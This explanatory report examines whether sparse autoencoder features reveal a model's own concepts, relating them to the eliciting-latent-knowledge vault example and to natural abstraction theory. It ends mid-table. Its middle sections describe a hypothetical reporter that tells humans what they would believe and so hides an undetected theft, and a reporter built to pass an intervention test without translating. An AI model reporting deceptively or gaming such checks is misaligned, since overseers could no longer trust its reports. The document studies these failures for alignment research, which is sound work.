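# Can Sparse Dictionary Features Identify a Model's Own Ontology?

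## Sparse dictionaries and the problem of identifying a model's ontology

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal numbers of a larger one as combinations of a few entries from a long dictionary. It is the most common form of sparse dictionary learning, and interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work inside, have applied it widely to language models. Many dictionary entries seem to respond to concepts, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. It is much less clear whether the larger network computes with these concepts, or whether they are one convenient description among several that fit the same numbers. This matters most to people who hope to learn what a model knows by reading its internals, because a readable description may omit or blur the variables they are looking for.

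### Neurons, superposition and directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the network computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. At some layers, each coordinate of this vector is a neuron. A few neurons each stand for one thing, but *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

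The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. In this report, a feature is a variable that the model itself represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained one to compress five input features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

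This packing causes interference, since activity in one feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. Rare features are seldom active together, however, and a nonlinear step can filter out small residues. An n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A real network could therefore hold far more features than neurons, although Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of their results from toy models would carry over to real networks.

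A neuron can become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Partly for this reason, the team stopped trying to build language models with monosemantic neurons and instead decomposed ordinary models after training.

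The decomposition needs an assumption about what to look for, and the standard one is that features are directions. If feature i has direction $W_i$ and currently takes the value $x_i$, the activation is the sum of all the $x_i W_i$. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The features can be complicated functions of the text, because the assumption only requires the step from feature values to activation to be linear. How far the assumption holds is still an open question. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak version, that some concepts are represented linearly, from a strong version, that all are. They find good support for the weak version and report counterexamples to the strong one in some models. They also note that later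 work has refuted an older formulation, that every feature is one-dimensional.

Researchers have not settled on a definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They worked with the third, though they conceded that it is slightly circular. They rejected the second because a system that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that no human yet understands, and that structure should still count as a feature. Conversely, a dictionary entry is not a variable of the model just because a person can label it. Many interpretability papers nevertheless call the entries "features", while Sharkey and colleagues use the more cautious word "latents".

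### The sparse autoencoder

The analyst starts with a large collection of activations and knows neither the feature directions nor the feature values. If there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of directions can add up to the same vector. The problem is tractable only because the analyst assumes sparsity and looks for a combination that uses few directions.

An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder maps an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with n coordinates to a list $\mathbf{f}$ of m latent values, where m is usually much larger than n, and the decoder maps the list back:

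$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W^{enc}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W^{dec}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}^{dec}$$

The matrices $W$ and offsets $\mathbf{b}$ are what the SAE learns. The function $\sigma$ is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so that a latent is either off or positive. Column i of $W^{dec}$ is the decoder direction of latent i, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training minimises a loss with two terms, given here in the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic:

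$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|W^{dec}_{\cdot,i}\|_2$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the total latent activity, weighted by λ. Each latent's value is multiplied by the length of its decoder direction, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the directions, without changing the reconstruction. Neither term depends on what the larger network later does with the activation.

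Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the data consist of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 4). A first SAE has two latents, with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its encoder copies the coordinates. It encodes (3, 4) as the latent values 3 and 4 and decodes them to 3·(1, 0) + 4·(0, 1) = (3, 4). The error is zero and the penalty is 7λ.

A second SAE has the same two directions and a third, (0.6, 0.8). Its encoder computes

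$$f_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad f_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - 2x_1), \quad f_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$$

For (3, 4), the three expressions equal −1, −2 and 5, so the latent values are 0, 0 and 5. Decoding gives 5·(0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), again without error, but the penalty is only 5λ. The second SAE gives the same results as the first on (2, 0) and (0, 2), so its overall loss is lower.

The network may have computed two quantities, with values 3 and 4, which the second SAE merges into one latent, or a single quantity with value 5, which the first SAE splits in two. The activations and the ranking by loss are the same in both cases, so they can't show which SAE has the right variables. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a more intuitive version with coloured shapes. Representing three colours and three shapes separately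 takes six latents, two of them active for each object. A dictionary with nine latents can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square" or "red circle", so that only one is active at a time.

### What the analyst decides

The equations leave a good deal open before training starts. The table gives the settings in the two Anthropic studies.

| Choice | Bricken and colleagues | Templeton and colleagues |
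|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | 512 to 131,072 latents | about 1, 4 and 34 million latents |
| Sparsity | L1 penalty, with a coefficient that varied between runs | L1 penalty with coefficient 5 |
| Activation function | ReLU | ReLU |
| Site in the model | the 512 neurons of a one-layer model | the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output), halfway through the model |
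| Training data | 8 billion activations | activations on text that resembles part of the model's pretraining data, without chat transcripts |

Other activation functions change how the analyst controls sparsity. TopK and BatchTopK keep only the largest latent values, while JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). TopK lets the analyst set L0, the number of latents active on an input, directly, whereas a penalty controls it only indirectly through λ. The analyst also has to choose a random seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights. No one has a substantive reason to prefer one seed to another, so if the dictionary depends on the seed, that is a difficulty for the view that the dictionary belongs to the model.

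The text used to train an SAE can determine whether it learns a latent for a given concept. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had one. The model could refuse such requests in both cases.

There is also no agreed standard for which setting is correct. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had no "ground truth" objective, and that they did not know how to balance reconstruction error against sparsity or how to recognise a good balance. Their dictionaries had fewer than 300 latents active per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the latents never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. They chose λ because it tended to give interpretable latents, which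 is a sensible engineering criterion but makes human legibility part of the selection.

### Ontology identification

An ontology here means the set of variables and relations a system uses to model the world. Two systems can behave alike but have different ontologies. For example, suppose two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that sum to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a 3×3 magic square, this game becomes tic-tac-toe, because the winning triples are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals. A program that adds and a program that looks for lines could play the same moves in every game, so an observer could not tell from their play alone which one has a variable for a sum and which has a variable for a corner.

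Ontology identification is the task of finding which parts of a system's internal model correspond to given human concepts. The term comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, posed the problem of specifying an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because its definition seems crisp: carbon atoms, each bound to four other carbon atoms. The companion article, Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, describes two obstacles to writing down this goal. The programmer may not know what carbon ultimately consists of, and even one who knows physics perfectly may not know how to find diamonds inside the agent's model of the world.

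The second obstacle is the one that concerns interpretability. The article considers an idealised agent whose hypotheses about the world are arbitrary computer programs that predict its sensory input, such as the stream from a webcam. The programmer can interpret a program's output because it is a prediction of the webcam's bits. The program may also contain a model of the world accurate down to the atom, but there is no general rule for counting diamonds from its internal states. Rewarding the agent for images of diamonds would not help, because it could put pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

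A correspondence may also fail to last. Suppose the programmers define the goal in terms of carbon atoms, which are basic objects in the agent's model, and the agent then discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains nuclei with six protons and no basic carbon atoms, so the goal no longer refers to anything. Arbital adds that more ordinary changes, such as finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds, would probably cause the same problem long before any new physics did.

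*Ontology identification*, a later copy of the article on the discussion forum LessWrong, sketches a possible solution. Designers might restrict the agent to models written in a rich language that humans know how to search, and hope that diamond would appear as a natural category, such as number 803,844 in a long list. A sparse dictionary closely resembles that list. In the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is number 31,164,353. But Yudkowsky's agent would build its models in the searchable language from the start, whereas an SAE supplies its list after the network has already learned without it.

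Two lines of alignment research would benefit if the dictionary's list of features were nonetheless the right one. The first, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when humans cannot check the answer. The second, natural abstraction, is the hypothesis that many different systems, including humans, converge on the same concepts.

### The "true features" conjecture

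The hope that SAEs would find the right list comes from a 2023 conjecture by Bricken and colleagues. They proposed that there is "some idealized set of features that dictionary learning would return" if it had an unlimited dictionary size, and they called its members "true features". On this view, a small dictionary covers the same features as the ideal one but with coarser latents, and enlarging it splits broad latents into several narrower ones (feature splitting). The exact number of latents would then matter little, since every dictionary would approximate the same underlying set.

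They hedged the conjecture in the same paper. Some features might form continuous families that need not have a unique description as a finite number of separate directions. If so, the "correct number of features" may not be well-posed. They were agnostic about whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought the recurrence of similar latents across two models pointed towards the former. Leask and colleagues later stated the ideal more strictly. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members do not divide into smaller units), and they doubt that SAEs find such a set.

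Bricken and colleagues also recognized that latents could in theory reflect structure in the training text and play no part in the network's function, so they checked this for the Arabic-script latent. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and when they set the latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. This is good evidence that the direction carries information the network uses, but weaker evidence that the network has a single variable for Arabic script. In the two-coordinate example above, setting the third latent to zero would disrupt any computation that depended on the activation (3, 4), whether the network had stored one quantity there or two. So even a clear label and a measurable effect don't settle whether the SAE has found a variable of the model or a unit that the model doesn't have, produced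 by the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty and the training text.

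## What eliciting latent knowledge requires of a recovered feature

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) gives the question a practical form. A recovered feature would help if people could read from it what the model knows, including in cases they can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and notes that the problem is closely related to ontology identification.

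### The vault and the two reporters

The running example is a vault that holds a diamond. The vault has a camera and machinery too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The core of the system is a predictor that uses the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video would look good to a human.

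A video can look good because the diamond is safe, or because the actions replaced it with a fake or tampered with the camera. The predictor can't treat these cases alike, because its internal computation has to reflect the hacking somehow in order to forecast what a hacked camera will show. The model therefore contains this information, although the predicted video doesn't show it.

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Humans supply the training answers, but only for situations they fully understand, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The researchers hope the reporter will keep answering correctly when situations become too complicated for humans to follow.

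To work out what the reporter might learn instead, the paper assumes the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities that let someone who observes a few variables infer the rest. The human's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. One can translate between them by scanning the points for the diamond and checking which of the human's categories its position falls under.

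A reporter that answers in this way is a direct translator. A second reporter, the human simulator, infers what a human would conclude from the actions and the video, including the predicted part, and ignores the points in space. If the humans made no mistakes in the training set, the two reporters give the same answers there, so their training loss is identical. Their answers differ only when a theft is good enough to fool a human, and then the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the humans mislabelled even one training case, the simulator would have the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistake.

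Better data does not solve the problem. A person could plan the tampering and then label the result, so that the labels are correct even in cases that would fool an onlooker. But a reporter could match those labels by simulating an onlooker who checks for every trick a person might think of. Similarly, if AI assistants taught the labellers new science, a reporter could simulate the better-informed labellers. The Alignment Research Center found the same weakness in several of the 197 proposals submitted to its contest. Its *ELK prize results* explains that a model trained on a series of increasingly careful evaluators might learn to imitate an even more careful one, who can still be wrong.

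### When the model has no variable for the diamond

So far, the diamond's location has been easy to infer from some of the predictor's variables. In their harder case, Christiano and colleagues suppose that humans give up their own Bayes net and adopt whichever one predicts the video best. Ideally the new net would add detail about, say, transistors and keep the old variables for diamonds and robbers, but in the worst case it drops those old variables. A person who reasoned with such a net could predict the video but could not label anything except the video.

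The mismatch might be that the model works with atoms where people think of solid objects, or with abstractions about society that never mention individual beliefs. Christiano and colleagues considered a clean physical mismatch unlikely and worried more about messy ones, in which the model's variables don't look like abstractions to a human. They thought language models might mostly use human concepts, and that some of the models' thinking might be alien and have no short explanation.

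Preferring the simplest reporter also fails when there is a mismatch. The human simulator has to contain a complete model of human reasoning, but its complexity doesn't grow with the predictor. The direct translator becomes more complex as the predictor's ontology gets further from the human one. If the predictor describes the room in terms of quantum fields, a rule that recovers the number of people in it may be more complicated than a model of a human observer.

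A dictionary might help here by shortening the translation. If one latent stood for "diamond present", the direct translator would only have to read one number. Christiano and colleagues accept that the problem is fairly easy when a single neuron answers the question. They think it is hard when a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals, because the structure people are looking for can then easily come from the reporter rather than the model. Similarly, if an SAE produced a tidy "diamond" latent from such a model, that structure could come from the SAE.

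In one respect, ELK requires less of a dictionary than Leask and colleagues require of canonical units, which must be unique, complete and atomic. Christiano and colleagues consider only a narrow version of ELK, with plain questions whose answers would be clear to anyone who saw what happened, so the dictionary can omit most of what the model represents. It can also split "diamond present" into a dozen latents, one for each part of the room, as long as the analyst knows all of them.

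Eliciting latent knowledge requires more of those latents, though. The paper does not formally define knowledge, but it lists three signs that together make a strong case that a model knows a fact: some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the fact, the model predicts better because of that correlation, and its prediction on the particular input is good because of the same feature. A latent that activates on the right inputs shows at most the first of these signs.

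### Labelling a latent from checkable cases

Suppose an analyst trains an SAE on the predictor's activations and looks for a latent that is on in every case labelled "diamond present" and off in every case labelled "diamond absent". A latent that fits this pattern could represent any of at least three variables.

| Case | Diamond is there | Camera shows a diamond | A human would think it is there | Label |
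|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | on | on | on | present |
| Open theft | off | off | off | absent |
| Thief visibly hangs a photograph before the camera | off | on | off | absent |
| Theft behind a screen that no human could detect | off | on | on | none that is reliable |

The third case, obvious tampering, rules out a latent for the camera image, so it is worth including in the labelled set. Only the fourth case separates a latent for the diamond from a latent for the human's belief, and nobody can label it. Christiano and colleagues mention the possibility of a latent for the human's belief, which they describe as a "human thinks there is a diamond" neuron.

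A single latent can't simulate a human, however, and can track human beliefs only if the predictor already computes them. Modeling those beliefs may do little to help a model predict footage of an empty vault, but it clearly helps a language model predict what people write. Restricting the search to single latents therefore excludes many human simulators, which is an advantage over training a reporter with free access to the activations. The advantage shrinks if the analyst trains a classifier on thousands of latents, because the classifier can do some of the inference itself.

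Chance can also produce a match. Take a dictionary of 16,384 latents, which is $2^{14}$, and suppose that each fires on half of the cases, independently of the others and of the diamond. One latent agrees with n yes/no labels with probability $2^{-n}$, so the expected number that fit all the labels by luck is

$$16{,}384 \times 2^{-n} = 2^{14-n}$$

With 14 labels, the expected number of matches is one, and the probability of at least one match is about 63%. With 24 labels, the expected number falls to about 0.001. For a dictionary of 34 million latents, the largest that Templeton and colleagues trained, it takes 25 labels to reduce the expected number to one. The number of candidates grows quickly if the analyst also accepts combinations, such as "the diamond is present when latents 38 and 187 agree". The smaller dictionary contains about 134 million pairs, so about one pair would fit any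 27 labels.

Real latents don't fire on half of the cases, and they aren't independent. If each fired on 1% of the cases, seven "present" and seven "absent" labels would leave almost no latents that match by chance. One "present" and thirteen "absent" labels would leave about 144, since a latent that is nearly always off matches nearly every "absent" label. Correlation matters more, because a latent for light glinting on glass, or for an undisturbed pedestal, will fit the labels far more often than the formula predicts, and eliminating it requires well-chosen cases.

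In the idealised calculation, each new label halves the number of chance matches. But new labels don't rule out a latent for human belief, which fits every label as long as the labellers are right. An analyst who starts with even odds between the diamond latent and the belief latent will therefore still have even odds, however many labels are added.

The SAE may not even learn separate latents for the diamond's presence and the human's belief about it. Suppose the predictor stores each in its own coordinate, as 0 or 1. Ordinary footage gives (1, 1) or (0, 0). Two separate latents represent (1, 1) with a total activity of 2, while one latent that points along the diagonal needs only 1.41, so the sparsity penalty is lower for the merged latent. An undetectable theft gives (0, 1). If only the merged latent is available, it fires at half its usual strength and reconstructs (0.5, 0.5), with a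 squared error of 0.5. If such thefts make up one in 10,000 training examples, this adds only 0.00005 to the average loss, and a dictionary of limited size would reduce its loss more by using the extra latent for something else. The latent labelled "diamond present" would then be half active during a theft, even though the predictor correctly represents the diamond as gone.

A larger dictionary, or training data with more tampering in it, could separate them. A second advantage of SAEs is that they train without labels, so the analyst can include complicated action sequences without knowing which ones involve a hidden theft. If two latents then fit all the labels but disagree on some unlabelled cases, the analyst at least learns that the labels were ambiguous.

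Christiano and colleagues recommend something similar for reporters in practice. They suggest training a varied collection and treating an action as suspect if any reporter reports tampering. A majority vote would be worse. The Alignment Research Center points out that agreement among reporters helps only if some of them are direct translators, and that it may favour human simulators if those are easier to learn. Flagging any disagreement suits a dictionary better, though the analyst would first need enough labels to remove the chance matches, which would otherwise cause constant false alarms.

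All this assumes that the model stores a given fact in the same place on every input. ARC's contest produced a counterexample to that assumption too. A predictor might keep a list of claims in some internal language, and a claim's position on the list might depend on which other facts the predictor detected first. Because a latent has a fixed decoder direction, in such a model it might represent a position on the list, regardless of the claim stored there, and no direction would mean "diamond present" on every input.

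### Finding a reading that makes the answers true

Logic gives a more general reason to distrust a match with the labels. In logic, an interpretation assigns objects and relations to the words of a language, and a sentence is true under the interpretation if those objects stand in those relations. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation. The sentences could be a teacher's answers about the vault, with words that refer to parts of the network. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular finite network has enough parts, but a large one allows an enormous number of assignments. One of them might make every answer true while assigning the network's representation of eggs to the word "diamond".

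Truth of this kind (model-theoretic truth) is easy to achieve, because the reporter is free to choose the reading. Its reports could be true of what the network represents under a scrambled reading and still be useless. If the teacher makes mistakes, a scrambled reading may even fit the teacher's answers better than the intended one. The calculation with 16,384 latents is a small instance of this problem, in which the reader can choose only among single latents. This is far more restrictive than allowing arbitrary functions of the activations, so readings that fit by accident are much rarer. But the analyst sets the restriction by choosing the dictionary, and can loosen it by training another one.

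The natural reply is to use evidence from how the network computes, which the answers don't contain. A variable for the diamond's presence should depend on events that move diamonds, and it should affect the predicted camera footage if the thief's screen later tears. A variable for human belief should depend on what is visible and affect predictions about what people do. Christiano and colleagues give a small example. People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute ten to be there at minute eleven. If the network had one neuron for each of these facts, with a strong connection between them, the connection would explain why the reporter's answers respect that expectation. A human simulator's answers would also respect it, but because the simulator looks for a story that a human would find coherent.

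The training history could further constrain how a latent is interpreted. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name and others passed it on. An analyst who watched a latent's direction emerge during training, and knew which data the model was learning from at the time, would have a comparable record of the latent's origin. One could also train a reporter on the judgements of interpretability experts, though it would learn their systematic errors too.

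Christiano and colleagues are cautious about how much this helps. Someone still has to decide which interpretation of the network is correct, by checking that interpretations of different parts fit together and that the concept comes from the network and not from the interpretation. They think fully defining those checks would amount to a plausible solution to ELK, and that without such a definition it's unclear whether a method that works now would work on a more capable model.

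Interventions illustrate the difficulty. One contest proposal was to make the smallest change to the predictor's state that flips the reporter's answer to one question, rerun the later computation, and check whether the other answers change sensibly. The Alignment Research Center responded with a reporter that passes this test without translating the predictor's knowledge. It monitors one part of the predictor for signs of tampering. When it detects any, it treats the change as a coded description of a hypothetical situation and answers as a human would if told to imagine that situation.

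That counterexample depends on a reporter trained to pass the test. An SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations, not to produce latents that survive an intervention. Intervening on a latent therefore gives better evidence than intervening on a trained reporter, at least until the analyst tests thousands of latents and keeps those that pass. Experiments that use SAEs to extract hidden knowledge partly test this argument. Research on natural abstraction addresses the choice of reading differently, by looking for conditions that would guarantee a translation between two models' variables.

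### Supplying the ontology in advance

An analyst could also skip the search and assign concepts to latents from the start. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on biographies of 1,000 invented people and chose six relations as their ontology: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. Their SAE had 100,000 ordinary latents and six reserved ones. They first trained it mainly to reconstruct activations, then added three weighted terms to the usual loss in a second stage. The first term rewards the SAE when the reserved latent for the relation in the question is the strongest of the six. The second penalises correlation between the reserved latents and the rest, and the third requires a small additional network to predict the answer from the six reserved latents alone.

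At layer 6 of 12, the correct latent was the strongest for every training question and for 91.2% of questions in phrasings that the SAE had not seen. At layer 0, it was the strongest for only about 23% of training questions. The team then asked about one relation while adding the direction for another. At an intervention strength of 2, GPT-2 switched to the correct answer for the second relation 85% of the time. For example, when asked for one person's work city, it gave her employer. At strength 10, the success rate fell to 23%.

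These results are good evidence that GPT-2's middle layers carry information about which relation a question concerns, and that simple directions can control it. They are much weaker evidence that the model divides questions into these six kinds, because Yang and colleagues chose the division, and the binding loss would have rewarded a latent for matching any other, such as one with a single category for both kinds of city. In the vault example, the method would have the same problem as the reporter, because a latent that tracks human belief satisfies a binding loss on checkable labels just as well as one that tracks the diamond.

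Yang and colleagues also measured how an ordinary SAE, without the second stage, represented the six relations, and found each spread over the equivalent of hundreds or thousands of latents. Their measure weights every latent by its average activity on questions about the relation, including latents that respond to all questions alike, so it probably exaggerates the spread. It also can't distinguish between GPT-2 representing the relations diffusely and the SAE splitting them up.

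### How far labels can carry a concept

Suppose a fully automatic method took a model and a finite set of human answers to easy questions, and returned a rule for answering harder ones. One candidate would be a program that picked a latent by its fit to the human answers, with no human investigation. For safety, it seems reasonable to require that the rule never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes". For usefulness, it seems reasonable to require that it correctly answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

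Although these requirements are modest, they make the new answers reliable, so one can add them to the easy set, train another predictor on different sensor data, and apply the method again. Combining two rules that produce no false positives gives a third that produces none. If every round finds a suitable predictor, the process can continue until it has answered every case correctly.

Some of those cases would require people to revise their concepts. If an operation turned a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules, its organs would all look sound, but it would starve because its body couldn't use any existing food. No one would be troubled if a diamond were mirrored in the same way. Whether "healthy" or "diamond" should extend to such a case depends on what people care about, and a set of easy factual answers contains little information about that. The method would have to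 stop extending the concepts at the right point or else extend them without limit, and either seems to require information it never received. On this argument, such a method probably can't exist.

This argument isn't a proof. It relies heavily on the assumption that every round finds a suitable predictor, which may presuppose the missing information. Also, no statistical method can guarantee perfect safety. If each of 100 rounds had an independent 1% chance of admitting a wrong answer, the chance of avoiding all errors would be only 37%. Finally, a method could decline to answer ambiguous cases, so that the mirrored dog never arises.

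Narrow ELK already includes the last of these defences, because people can agree that a diamond stolen behind a perfect screen is gone without needing a new concept. The argument therefore mainly undermines the hope that a label learned from easy cases will hold in every situation, however strange. People who study a model's parts until they understand them can notice when a concept no longer fits and decide what they want it to mean, so the argument doesn't count against their approach.

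## What natural abstraction requires of a recovered feature

In the vault example, no finite set of labels could settle which of the predictor's variables the word "diamond" should refer to. The natural abstraction hypothesis suggests that the structure of the physical world leads people and machines to nearly the same concepts, which would help narrow the choice. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, who proposed the hypothesis, splits it into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, for instance, but someone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only the gear's angle of rotation. The second claim is that people use these summaries as their everyday concepts, and the third is that a wide variety of learning systems come to use approximately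 the same summaries.

If the hypothesis is true, a predictor that models the vault well probably has some variable for the diamond, because later events depend on the diamond's position. *AI alignment*, a short proposal for testing the hypothesis on large language models, argues that if it holds, the difficulty of translating between a model's ontology and ours would be bounded, and so the hard case of ELK would be avoided in practice.

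It would also reduce the number of labels an analyst needs. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must rule out nearly all possible referents before they hear the word. In the earlier calculation, ruling out chance matches took well over a dozen labels. A child who needs three or four examples must be choosing from a much shorter list, or from one that starts with the most likely candidates.

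The natural abstraction hypothesis may hold only in a weaker form. Languages, cultures and academic fields divide up the world differently, even though human brains are very similar, and this counts against a single best set of concepts. There might instead be a limited range of useful concepts, including ours. This would still help an analyst reading a sparse dictionary, since "diamond" would be somewhere in that range, but they would have to find it among the alternatives.

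### Temperature

*The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) uses chaos to explain the standard example, a gas in a closed box. Whenever two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their velocities grows by some factor, so an observer who starts with even a tiny error soon loses track of the individual molecules. Collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the size of the box. After a short time, the best possible prediction of the gas's motion depends only on those three quantities.

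The argument doesn't depend on how the observer's mind works. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all lose the same details and keep the same three numbers. Temperature is another way to express the energy when the other two are fixed. If a neural network predicts such gases as well as anyone can, its activations must therefore contain the temperature in some form, but the argument doesn't establish which form.

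### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell generalise the example with the idea of a natural latent. In statistics, a latent variable is an unobserved variable used to explain the data. An SAE latent need not be a latent variable in this sense.

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observable parts of the world, such as two well-separated chunks of the gas, and let Λ be a latent variable. Λ is natural over the two parts if it satisfies two conditions. Mediation requires the parts to be independent of each other once Λ is known:

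$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

Redundancy requires that each part alone is enough to work out Λ. That is, there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that, with probability 1,

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Temperature approximately satisfies both conditions. Measuring one chunk of the gas gives a precise estimate of the temperature of the whole, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk provides almost no further information about the state of a distant one.

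Each condition is trivial to satisfy on its own. A complete record of every molecule mediates between the chunks because it accounts for all the correlation between them, but no single chunk reveals it. A constant, such as the number 7, is redundant because it is known without examining any chunk, but it explains none of that correlation.

### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell start from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous: two models can make identical predictions and have completely different internal structures. In the number game described earlier, the program that adds and the program that looks for lines are a small example. The theorem gives conditions under which a variable in one model must still be a function of a variable in the other.

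Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. The theorem assumes that they agree on how to divide the observables into $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that they assign the same probabilities to them:

$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^A] = P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^B]$$

Here $M^A$ and $M^B$ are the two models, which may disagree about anything else. The result also assumes that Alice's latent $\Lambda^A$ and Bob's latent $\Lambda^B$ both satisfy mediation, so that each fully explains the connection between the two parts. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that $\Lambda^A$ is a function of $\Lambda^B$, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if $\Lambda^A$ is natural.

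We can see why a natural latent is sufficient by fixing the value of Bob's latent. Mediation then makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. Redundancy makes $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ always equal. Independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so Alice's latent has a single value for each value of Bob's.

Alice's latent must be redundant, meaning that $X_1$ alone reveals it and so does $X_2$ alone, because Bob could use either variable as his latent. $X_1$ mediates trivially, since $X_2$ adds no information about $X_1$ once $X_1$ is known. If Bob uses $X_1$, Alice's latent can be a function of his only if $X_1$ alone reveals it, and the same argument applies to $X_2$.

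If Alice is a human and Bob is an AI, Alice can learn that Bob's variables determine her concept by checking that the concept is natural, without looking inside Bob. This guarantee is less useful for reading a dictionary, because it doesn't limit how complicated the function from Bob's variables to her concept can be. The theorem wouldn't make it any easier to count the people in a room from its quantum fields, the kind of translation that worried Christiano and colleagues. It also doesn't imply that Alice's concept has its own direction in Bob's activations.

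The theorem also assumes agreement, and a predictor that foresees an undetectable theft assigns different probabilities to what happens next than the vault's owner does. The theorem still applies to the observables on which they agree, such as ordinary footage. But the resulting translation is guaranteed to be right only in cases that the shared distribution treats as possible, and the owner wants to use it in cases that distribution rules out.

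### Two cases with bits

Three independent fair coin flips give bits a, b and c, and the two parts are $X_1 = (c, a)$ and $X_2 = (c, b)$. The bit c is an exact natural latent because each part reveals it and, given c, only the independent bits a and b remain. If Alice's latent is c and Bob's is $(c, a)$, Bob can recover Alice's by ignoring a. If Alice's were $(c, a)$ and Bob's were $(c, b)$, both would still mediate between the parts, but Bob could not work out a.

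Now let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be single fair bits that disagree 10% of the time. An exact natural latent would need $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ always. Since all four combinations of the two bits occur, both functions must be constant. A constant explains none of the dependence between the bits, which is 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits, where H(0.1) ≈ 0.47 is the entropy, or average uncertainty in bits, of an event with a 10% chance. The table compares the constant with two alternatives.

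| Latent | Uncertainty about it given $X_1$ | Uncertainty about it given $X_2$ | Dependence it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| a constant | 0 | 0 | 0.53 bits |
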